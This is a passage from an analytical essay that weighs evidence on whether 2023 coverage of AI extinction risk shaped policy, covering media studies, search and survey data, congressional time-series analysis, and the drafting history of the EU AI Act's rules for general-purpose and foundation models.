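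Existential risk appeared somewhat more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%). The same three researchers studied six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) and used a broader category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of American articles about AI's harms. That category also includes ordinary unreliability, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction risk. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and the loss of human control.

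*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion articles published in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. A search found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three native speakers read these 74 and classified them by their central argument, without relying on software. Thirty-one dealt with short-term risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, and 11 with long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones. The other 32 did not make risk a central argument.

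The number of Swedish articles began to climb in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, and articles on short-term risk increased the most. On 18 February, before the letter, one newspaper printed an accusation that leading AI companies were playing Russian roulette. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. The sample is tiny, and politicians have many other places to speak. Still, if Swedish politicians had taken up the extinction warnings with any enthusiasm, at least one would probably have said so in a newspaper by October.

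Attention to AI risk in a broad sense continued after the spike. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that articles on AI-related risks rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. News about risks to companies and investors was still growing when interest in extinction had already dropped, so anyone who compares policy before and after "coverage fell" has to specify which kind of coverage they mean.

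### Google searches

The drop is clearest in Google searches. Searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back by the end of the year. An analysis published online late that year used search data from 1 January 2022 onwards to test whether the extinction warnings had drawn public interest away from AI's present harms. In simplified form, its model was

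Y = βX + γA + u

where Y is interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias, X is interest in existential risk, A is interest in AI generally and u stands for everything else. All the search series were in standard deviations, so β shows how far interest in the topic moved when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation and interest in AI stayed the same.

| Search topic | Estimated effect, β | 95% interval |
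|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The Algorithmic Justice League is an American group that campaigns against biased AI, and Bender is the linguist who accused the industry of crying monster. The interval included zero for ten of the fourteen topics tested. The two clear positive results suggest that the extinction debate may have brought its critics some extra attention. The copyright result is weaker evidence than it seems, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

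Reading β as an effect assumes that the other influences on searches for existential risk were independent of the other influences on searches for the other topic. This is unlikely, because an event such as a televised hearing that covered both extinction and copyright would have increased searches for both. The analyst accepted that the model probably left out such common causes and regarded the result as weak evidence. The data also cover only what the public searched for and include no measure of what officials did.

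### What the warnings did to readers

Coverage could influence politicians through voters only if it changed what voters thought. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, tested this in April 2023 with seven articles and videos from the American and British media. For each item, the group recruited 50 people in the United States online and questioned them before and after they read or watched it. The items included Yudkowsky's TIME article and another TIME article by the group's own director, Otto Barten, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

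Participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. After reading an article in The Economist, 52% gave AI more prominence than before, compared with 48% for Yudkowsky's article and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Yudkowsky's readers also raised their estimate of the likelihood of extinction from AI by an average of 11 percentage points, the largest increase among the seven items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

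These results are weak evidence about lasting opinion. Participants answered a question about extinction right after reading an article about AI and extinction, and many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers described no control group, such as people who read about something else, and did not follow up with participants. With 50 people per item, the four-point gap between The Economist and Yudkowsky is a difference of two people.

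Comparing the survey rounds is more useful. Before the experiment showed them anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 12.3% of a new group in April 2023. The Observatory reported this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%. The change suggests the idea was spreading outside the experiment, though at least 80% of the April participants had heard of ChatGPT, and the Observatory thought news about ChatGPT might explain it.

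In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Without an earlier poll using the same words, nobody can tell how many would have agreed before the statement came out. The paper also describes a survey of people who attended a discussion at Harvard. Agreement among the 89 participants rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, but there was little room for it to rise in an audience that had chosen to attend.

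A much stronger set of experiments, on other subjects, shows that news can change what people talk about. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. For each experiment, they picked two weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one in which a few of the outlets would publish articles on an agreed subject. Because the choice was random, outside events could not systematically explain any increase in discussion of the subject. Over the week, the articles increased Twitter posts in the broad policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume.

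If a few small outlets can get the public to discuss a topic more, the coverage of spring 2023 very probably made more Americans talk about the dangers of AI. But King and colleagues measured posts by the public, not whether legislators then acted. Researchers also can't randomise when the world's newspapers report events such as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.

### What it means for coverage to "lead" policy

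Legislators paid more attention to AI in 2023. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, which found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The 2023 count covers 49 countries. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as in 2022, and 14 became law.

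Annual totals cannot show whether the increase came before or after the warnings. For that, researchers use series with many short intervals and a method called vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. With weekly data on Congress, the press and the public, and two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁N(t−1) + c₂N(t−2) + d₁P(t−1) + d₂P(t−2) + e(t)

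Here C(t) is the number of messages about AI from members of Congress in week t, N is the number of newspaper articles, P is the number of messages from the public and e(t) is the part the model cannot predict. The equations for newspapers and the public have the same form. Newspapers "lead" Congress if including their past articles makes the model better at predicting Congress's messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, although it shows only that one series helps predict another.

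A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method traces an effect. Suppose Congress sends C(t) = 2 + 0.5C(t−1) + 0.1N(t−1) messages in week t, where N(t−1) is the number of newspaper articles published the week before. If newspapers publish 20 articles every week, Congress settles at 8 messages a week. If they publish 30 articles in one week and then return to 20, Congress sends 9 messages the following week, then 8.5, then 8.25, gradually returning to 8. Researchers call this path an impulse response. The extra messages add up to 2.

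The method can show an effect of coverage where there was none. Suppose OpenAI releases a new model. Reporters write about it that evening, and congressional offices, which need longer to prepare a statement, comment the following week. Newspapers would lead Congress in the data even if no member had read an article. Newspapers also preview scheduled events, so articles about a summit can appear weeks before ministers speak there, although the summit is the reason for the articles. The method can also miss a real effect, because the lagged terms don't capture reactions within the same week.

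### Congress and AI between 2017 and 2019

Schiff, whose three competing images of AI were discussed earlier under punctuated equilibrium, applied these methods to American data from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to identify tweets and articles that discussed innovation, ethics or competition with China. A tweet or article could cover more than one of these topics.

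He first compared the three groups' output within the same week, using an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which accounts for each series' own trends. The table shows how much one group's weekly output changed when another group's output rose by one standard deviation. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed.

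| Association tested | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public on Congress | 22.4% (0.003) | 20.2% (0.015) | 13.1% (0.149) | 3.7% (0.733) |
| New York Times on Congress | 13.1% (0.024) | 18.0% (0.012) | 13.6% (0.079) | 3.7% (0.736) |
| Congress on New York Times | 8.5% (0.01) | 9.0% (0.003) | 6.1% (0.119) | 1.2% (0.74) |
| Congress on public | 2.4% (0.002) | 1.7% (0.042) | 2.8% (0.161) | 1.4% (0.694) |

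The percentage increases represent few tweets, because members of Congress rarely tweeted about AI. The baseline was 6.66 tweets a week from the entire Congress. A surge in public discussion was associated with about one and a half extra tweets, and a surge in New York Times coverage with slightly less than one.

Schiff then used vector autoregression with two weekly lags to test whose attention to AI changed first. Changes in public discussion preceded changes in congressional attention and accounted for about 9% to 10% of its variation, but not the reverse. Changes in New York Times coverage may also have preceded changes in congressional attention, but the effect was smaller and its confidence interval included zero. So even the best available study gives only weak evidence that newspapers lead Congress on AI. The evidence for public discussion is stronger, though it comes from people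 who use the hashtag #AI, who are unlikely to be typical voters.

He concludes that the public influenced Congress when it discussed AI's economic side, but played no special role in drawing attention to ethics. The first conclusion has reasonable support, but the second is less secure. The estimates for ethics are uncertain rather than close to zero, and the New York Times estimate for ethics, 13.6%, is about the same as the one for AI as a whole. The keywords also did not separate the subjects well in long articles. Because one matching word was enough, about 90% of the New York Times articles counted as discussing innovation and 68% as discussing ethics.

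Schiff is cautious about claiming causation, noting that an outside event could have influenced both Congress and the public, and that his models do not include such events or the electoral calendar.

### Why the data cannot be stretched to 2023

None of Schiff's categories matches the warnings of 2023. Researchers grouped safety under AI ethics with many other concerns, including racial bias and privacy. Even a precise result about ethics in 2018 would therefore not show how members of Congress react when the head of OpenAI signs a statement about extinction.

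Schiff's models are linear, so they predict ten times the response to a rise in coverage ten times as large. If Jones and Baumgartner are right about friction, the response would not be proportional, and data from three fairly quiet years cannot show what would happen in a year like 2023. Schiff's small estimates could then greatly understate the effect of a sudden wave of alarm. They could also overstate it, since a tweet takes a politician almost no effort and meets little friction.

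Coverage may affect what policymakers tweet without affecting the laws they pass. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst (2006) reviewed earlier research and found that some studies reported strong media effects and others hardly any. They argued that much of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Coverage is more likely to affect symbolic agendas, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, than substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. They also expected the effect to depend on the subject, whether different outlets carried the same message, and whether an election was near.

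On this view, conditions in spring 2023 favoured a strong symbolic response. Few people had direct experience of catastrophic AI, so people depended on the media for information about it, and many outlets carried the same warnings at once. The theory gives much less reason to expect coverage to determine a computing threshold in a regulation.

Research on other subjects also shows that legislators follow some groups more than others. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá et al., 2019) used vector autoregression on tweets by members of Congress and several groups of citizens, covering 100 topics. According to Schiff's summary, the general public did not lead Congress, but people who followed politics closely and a party's own supporters did to a modest extent. Schiff's own result for AI was different, perhaps because people who tweet about #AI resemble an attentive minority more than the public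 at large. The 2019 study suggests that, in 2023, a poll showing widespread worry may have mattered less to legislators than a few hundred informed people who kept writing to their offices.

### Risk language in European documents

European studies have mostly compared the language of official documents before and after a major event. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the stories in them about AI stayed largely the same, even after the release of ChatGPT. The documents continued to present AI as something governments could control, call for coordinated regulation and feature heroes and beneficiaries prominently. CAIS, a German internet research institute unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, summarises their work in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

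This counts against the strongest version of the theory, in which a wave of alarm replaces one image of a technology with another. If members of the Parliament had come to see AI mainly as a threat to human survival, the stories in their documents should have changed. It is weaker evidence about individual provisions, because a negotiator can add a testing duty for powerful models and still describe AI as a promising technology that needs sensible rules.

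*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) used software that groups passages by topic to compare EU policies from before and after the AI Act. It found that the emphasis on risk stayed steady, while enforcement received more attention and AI's effects on work and the environment received less. The steady emphasis on risk is unsurprising, because the Commission had built its 2021 proposal for the Act around levels of risk. A topic called "risk" could also stay the same size while its contents shifted from unfair hiring software to loss of control over AI.

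*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) combined automated text analysis with close reading to study how EU policy documents and news articles discussed the risks of general-purpose AI around two events, the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. The themes that stood out were cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education about AI and the consequences of risks that occur at scale. The last theme is the closest to the concern behind the systemic-risk tier, but it also includes risks other than extinction or a machine out of control, such as a faulty model that thousands of companies have built into their products. Shared themes do not show who influenced whom, since journalists report on what officials publish.

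Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) argue in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* that distrust moves a new technology from public awareness into politics. They support this by analysing public statements about AI, early aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkouts. Alarming coverage could increase such distrust, but so could using a chatbot that invents facts. The European Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021, so distrust in 2023 can at most explain later changes to it.

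### The missing test

No published study seems to have directly tested whether coverage of catastrophic risk changed particular AI bills or provisions in 2023 and 2024. The closest studies measure coverage but not policy, measure official language but not coverage of extinction risk, or examine only an earlier period.

Such a test would be hard even with perfect records, because GPT-4 and the warnings arrived so close together that coverage of both rose at the same time. If the weekly numbers of ChatGPT stories and extinction stories had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect would be 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2, times as large as if they were uncorrelated. A researcher would need roughly ten times as many weeks of data to reach the same precision.

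The policy side has even fewer observations. Members of Congress can tweet every week, but EU negotiators produced only a handful of official drafts of the AI Act, and the American president's order was a single event.

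## EU drafts from 2021 to June 2023: rules for general-purpose models before and after the pause letter

The AI Act went through too few drafts for a statistical test, but a clause-by-clause comparison shows when each duty first appeared. EU governments had agreed on duties for the makers of general-purpose AI by 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out and four months before the pause letter. In the spring of 2023 the European Parliament wrote a different and broader set of duties, and the politicians who negotiated it cited the letter. Any influence the letter had on the Parliament's rules must be in what they added to or changed in the governments' version.

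The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then each prepare their own version before negotiating a joint text. Countries take turns chairing the Council's meetings for six months, and the chair drafts the Council's compromises. A "Slovenian" or "French" text is an attempt to win over all the governments and may not reflect that country's own preferences. In the Parliament, members called rapporteurs lead the drafting, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with them.

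### A law organised by use

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use, which left no obvious place for a model without a particular purpose. The Commission came closest to a rule for such models in recital 60, where it wrote that suppliers of software tools, "pre-trained models" and data should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the firms that used them. Recitals introduce and explain a law but create no duties of their own. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images, and expected firms to get the information they needed from their suppliers. The word "chatbot" appears once in the proposal's 108 pages, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's Reuters article *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*.

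In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in a public consultation in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose models. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the institute, which later wrote the pause letter, and he helped to shape the Act's final rules on such models. A campaigner's account of his own organisation's foresight would be weak evidence alone, but this one is consistent with the Council's work on the same gap, which was under way by November.

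### The Council's texts, November 2021 to December 2022

Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021 and circulated the first compromise text on 29 November. This text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems. Selling or using such a system did not by itself bring it under the law. But anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, for example by building it into software for screening job applicants, counted as the provider of the result and took on a provider's duties. The article treated open-source systems the same way.

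Uuk writes that Slovenia "floated the idea" that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, while Kutterer writes that Slovenia "explicitly excluded" it. The wording of Article 52a supports both descriptions, because the special treatment it gave general-purpose AI was an exemption for the maker. Kutterer's is the better guide to the legal effect, since a reader of Uuk's account alone could easily think that Slovenia had proposed duties for companies like OpenAI. But Kutterer's readers could think that the draft didn't cover general-purpose AI at all, when a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model would still have had to meet every requirement for hiring tools.

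The Council of the EU's progress report (2021) on the Slovenian text justifies the new rules on the grounds that the maker of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether a firm that built the system into its own product obeyed the law. The drafters already knew about generative AI when they wrote the exemption, since the same draft mentions systems that produce text, video or images, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

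France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, and its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), reversed the exemption by deleting Article 52a. The text put duties on the maker of any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose or form part of a high-risk product. The maker would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, and make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure. It would also have to write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and give firms that built on the system the information they needed to obey the law. Makers would check their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

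The French text had two large exemptions, one for small and medium-sized firms and one for makers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. The second required good faith, so a maker with sufficient reason to expect misuse could not rely on it.

In September 2022, under the Czech presidency, a draft by the Council of the EU (2022) replaced the direct duties with an instruction to the Commission to specify them later in an implementing act. Implementing acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gave the Commission eighteen months from the Act's entry into force to do this. The official reason was to leave the member states with the final say. Kutterer adds that it avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging.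 Makers could still escape the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith.

The member states' ambassadors approved this version unanimously on 18 November 2022. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", its position for the coming negotiations with the Parliament. ChatGPT came out six days before the ministers met, after the ambassadors had sent them the text. The Council of the EU's press release (2022) of 6 December describes the same arrangement for general-purpose AI, so that arrangement was not a response to ChatGPT.

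Industry was already fighting these rules. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, refers to the association's position paper of 11 November, which opposed any inclusion of general-purpose AI in the Act. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the logic of a risk-based law. Firms rarely lobby against a provision they don't expect to become law. The Council had already agreed on a text with the same basic duty, and industry had contested it, so almost certainly neither ChatGPT nor the coverage of 2023 was the reason the Council wanted to regulate the makers of general-purpose AI.

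### The Parliament's change of course

The Parliament was slower. Its two rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. According to Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, they reportedly suggested in February 2023 adding generative AI "such as ChatGPT" to the law's list of high-risk systems. But that month Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He called it a separate discussion and said he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator.

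The two positions conflict less than they seem. Adding an entry to a list of high-risk systems is much less work than writing rules for the models those systems are built on, and Tudorache may have meant only that he did not intend to write such rules. Still, the February suggestion shows that ChatGPT had led the rapporteurs to consider generative AI before the pause letter.

By mid-April 2023, the European Parliament was drafting detailed duties for the makers of "foundational models". They appear in Article 28b of a working draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), whose file name is dated 14 April. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who were negotiating the law published a letter promising such rules. Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four of the politicians involved and two other people close to the talks. They describe eleven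 days of drafting that ended with an agreed text on 27 April.

If the file name is right, the main duties were drafted before the eleven days that Reuters describes, and the groups used those days to finish the work. Tudorache told Reuters that he was surprised by how easily the groups had agreed. Their agreement is easier to understand if they began with a full draft.

The European Parliament (2023) adopted the final version of Article 28b on 14 June. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, the MEPs defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing such a model, its maker would have to:

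- identify and reduce the harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check the suitability of its data sources and look for bias in them;
- test the model's performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its development;
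- limit its use of energy and other resources, once technical standards existed;
- write documentation for firms that built on the model, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Makers of generative AI would also have to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

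| Text | Duties for the makers of general-purpose AI | How a maker could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None, apart from a non-binding request to cooperate | No need |
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | None, unless the maker itself gave the system a regulated purpose | Leave the purpose to other firms |
| French text, May 2022 | Some of the requirements for high-risk AI, if the system might have a high-risk use | Rule out high-risk uses in good faith, or be a small or medium-sized firm |
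| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Requirements for high-risk AI, adapted later by the Commission, if the system might have a high-risk use | Rule out all high-risk uses in good faith |
| Parliament's Article 28b, June 2023 | Testing, risk reduction, documentation and registration for every foundation model | Neither a ban on risky uses nor an open-source licence was enough |

### What was old and what was new in Article 28b

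The Parliament's drafters reused a good deal of the Council's work. The French text of May 2022 justified its duties by the "peculiar nature" of general-purpose systems and the need for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" (the series of firms from the maker of a model to the seller of a finished product), and it called for "proportionate and tailored" requirements. The April draft used almost the same words, replacing "peculiar" with "particular" and "tailored" with "more specific". It also kept the duties to manage risks, control data, write documentation and store it for ten years.

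The largest change was in what triggered the duties. Under the Council's text, a maker had duties only if its system might have a high-risk use, and it could usually avoid them by forbidding such uses. Article 28b imposed duties on every maker of a foundation model, however customers used it. Gstrein and colleagues call the June text the first to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI, and this change best supports their view.

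Some of the tests were also new, including one for "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The term does not appear in the pause letter, so the drafters probably took it from specialists who were advising them or whose work they had read. The April draft also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". It required a new AI Office to set that threshold and record the training runs that exceeded it, but gave no number. These provisions on large training runs are the part of the draft closest to the subject of the pause letter.

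Article 28b seems to have been written shortly before the April draft. In that draft, several clauses of the neighbouring Article 28 are marked with the numbers of amendments that MEPs had already tabled, but none of the clauses in Article 28b are. This fits Tudorache's remark in February, and it makes the spring of 2023 the right period to search for a cause.

### ChatGPT and the letter as rival causes

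The best evidence for the letter's influence is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, published by the twelve MEPs with the most control over the Parliament's version of the AI Act. They were both rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs, and two members who had prepared opinions for other committees, and their political groups ranged from the Greens to the nationalist right. They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns, disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", and accepted its core message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They also said they were determined to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the Act, and called for a world summit on AI.

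The timing also supports the case that the letter influenced the MEPs. ChatGPT was already very popular when Tudorache said in February that the law would not deal with generative AI in depth, so its popularity alone had evidently not changed his mind. The MEPs made their commitment nineteen days after the pause letter became public.

But other events between February and April could also have changed politicians' minds. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. At the end of the month Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, accusing OpenAI of collecting personal data unlawfully. Coulter and Mukherjee report that the runaway popularity of such products had led Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, and others to call for regulation, and that the pause letter then "took it up a notch".

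The MEPs wrote that public access to powerful AI, together with a year of rapid improvement, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They then said that the Act needed extra rules for general-purpose systems, and only afterwards mentioned the letter. They wrote that they "took note" of it, though they could have said that it persuaded them if it had.

On 17 April the MEPs said they were determined to write rules that, if the file name is right, they had largely drafted by 14 April. This makes their commitment weaker evidence of the letter's influence than it first appears. The draft came about two weeks after the letter, which is enough time for the letter to have had an effect. But the draft also marks changes from a previous version. If that version predates the letter and contains the same duties, the duties did not come from the letter. If the first version dates from April,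 the letter may still have been their source.

Later accounts mostly credit ChatGPT. Wolff and colleagues attribute the change in European regulators' thinking to its release. So does Uuk, who writes that ChatGPT made the gap in the law "politically impossible to ignore" and that the urgency it created shaped the Parliament's position. He does not mention the pause letter, although his own institute published it and would benefit from the credit. Methodologists value statements that go against the speaker's interest, and this omission is a little like one. But leaving out the letter also makes it easier for Uuk to defend the EU's ability to adapt and to show that the institute had identified the problem back in 2021.

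Gstrein and colleagues cite another insider, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, one of the twelve MEPs. Zenner described the Parliament's aim in 2023 as a "holistic value chain" approach, which meant dealing with problems in the model as well as in the finished product. Gstrein and colleagues give bias in language as an example of harm, not loss of control. The Parliament's approach extended the reasoning in the French text to more companies.

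The MEPs' mention of the letter is weak evidence that it influenced them, because politicians announcing new AI rules in April 2023 would naturally refer to the most famous document on the subject. If there was an 80% chance that they would cite the letter after being influenced by it and a 50% chance that they would cite it anyway, the citation multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.6. These percentages are guesses, but the citation would be strong evidence only if the second one were very small.

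On balance, ChatGPT and its successor account for most of the change, and the letter probably added some urgency. The letter most plausibly influenced the decision to cover foundation models in this law instead of a later one. In February, Tudorache expected to leave them out, but in April politicians from rival groups cited the letter when they publicly promised to include them. There is much less sign that the duties themselves came from the letter. Most came from the Council's texts or applied familiar ideas, such as quality management and registration, to a new kind of product.

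### Copyright, strictness and timing

One of the most contested rules in the Parliament's text concerned copyright, not catastrophic risk. According to Coulter and Mukherjee, Tudorache and Benifei proposed on 17 April, the day the MEPs published their letter, that makers of generative AI should disclose the copyrighted material they had used in training. The working draft dated 14 April already contains the rule, so the rapporteurs either showed colleagues a rule they had already written or proposed it earlier than Reuters was told. Voss wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission, but the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive.

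The rule arose from concern about money and control over creative work. Getty Images was suing over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and critics had attacked OpenAI for refusing to describe its training data. The pause letter did not mention copyright. Without it, photographers, publishers and authors would have had the same complaint and the same reasons to press it in Brussels. The letter most likely had no effect on this rule, and the arrival of generative AI was enough to prompt it. The rule stayed in the final Act, under which makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, as Uuk notes, even if they release the model under an open-source licence.

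Alarm did not push the Parliament steadily towards stricter rules. In February, before the pause letter, the rapporteurs had suggested a high-risk classification, which was in one respect stricter than what the Parliament adopted in June. Svenja Hahn, a liberal shadow rapporteur, told Reuters that people inside and outside the Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as high-risk, and that the negotiators had chosen neither. She called the result "innovation-friendly".

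Article 28b itself became looser in several ways between the April draft and the June vote:

| Subject | Working draft, April 2023 | Adopted text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | Required for reducing risks and testing the model | One example of an appropriate method |
| Business customers | Makers had to verify their identity and make random checks on how they used the model | Absent from Article 28b |
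| Serious incidents | Makers had to notify national authorities | Absent from Article 28b |
| Copyright | Disclose the use of protected training data | Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of it |
| Energy and resources | No duty | Reduce and measure their use |

Customer checks and serious incident reports are among the first rules one would expect from legislators who feared that someone might use a model to cause a disaster, or that a model might escape control. The drafters removed both from the article during the two months in which Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. But the negotiators had reached their main agreement by 27 April, so they may have made the cuts before either event. The comparison is evidence against a simple link between more coverage and stricter rules, but it cannot show how the drafters reacted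 to any particular headline.

The evidence on timing is clearer, and none of it suggests that the warnings made the Parliament finish sooner. When the Council finished its text in November 2022, the Parliament's two lead committees were due to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted on 11 May, about six weeks after that quarter ended. Eleven days is quick for Brussels, but the process was running late, and the decision to add rules for foundation models may have caused part of the delay.

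The extinction statement came out on 30 May, nineteen days after the committees had voted, so it could have affected only the full Parliament's vote on 14 June. That vote was not close. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions.

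## The last months of the EU negotiation: systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Parliament's vote in June 2023 allowed the trilogue to begin, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a final text. Negotiators worked out the stricter rules for the most capable models, now in Articles 51 and 55 of the Act, between October and December, months after the spring's warnings. They based this new tier of rules on an EU law about online platforms and measured models by the computation used to train them, as AI governance researchers had proposed. The warnings are easiest to recognise in the list of risks that accompanies the rules.

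### A tier for the most capable models

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023. It had to reconcile the governments' rules, which depended on high-risk uses, with the Parliament's Article 28b, which covered every foundation model.

By October the negotiators were discussing tiers for AI models. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might "not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would have checked these models regularly, and the models' developers would have needed a strong plan for reducing risks. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten companies made such models.

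Tiers addressed the practical objection that Article 28b's duties were too heavy for small firms. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, made the case for tiers to the negotiators on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. Bas argued that a separate category would spare most developers, and that legislators could justify stricter duties for the companies in it because there would be only a handful of them.

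The press reported the plan on 17 October, but Microsoft had evidently heard of it earlier. In a paper dated 13 October, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request, the company asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

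### France, Germany and Italy object

At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that the makers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to a Euractiv article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Fortune (2023) reported that companies using the models for high-risk purposes would still face strict rules. An unnamed member of the Parliament's team called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*.

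France and Germany both had AI companies to protect. The French start-up Mistral launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million four weeks later. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

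The complaint about costs was probably exaggerated. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the whole of Article 28b would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The organisation was campaigning for stricter rules, so its estimate is not neutral either, but even a cost several times higher would still be a small part of the budget.

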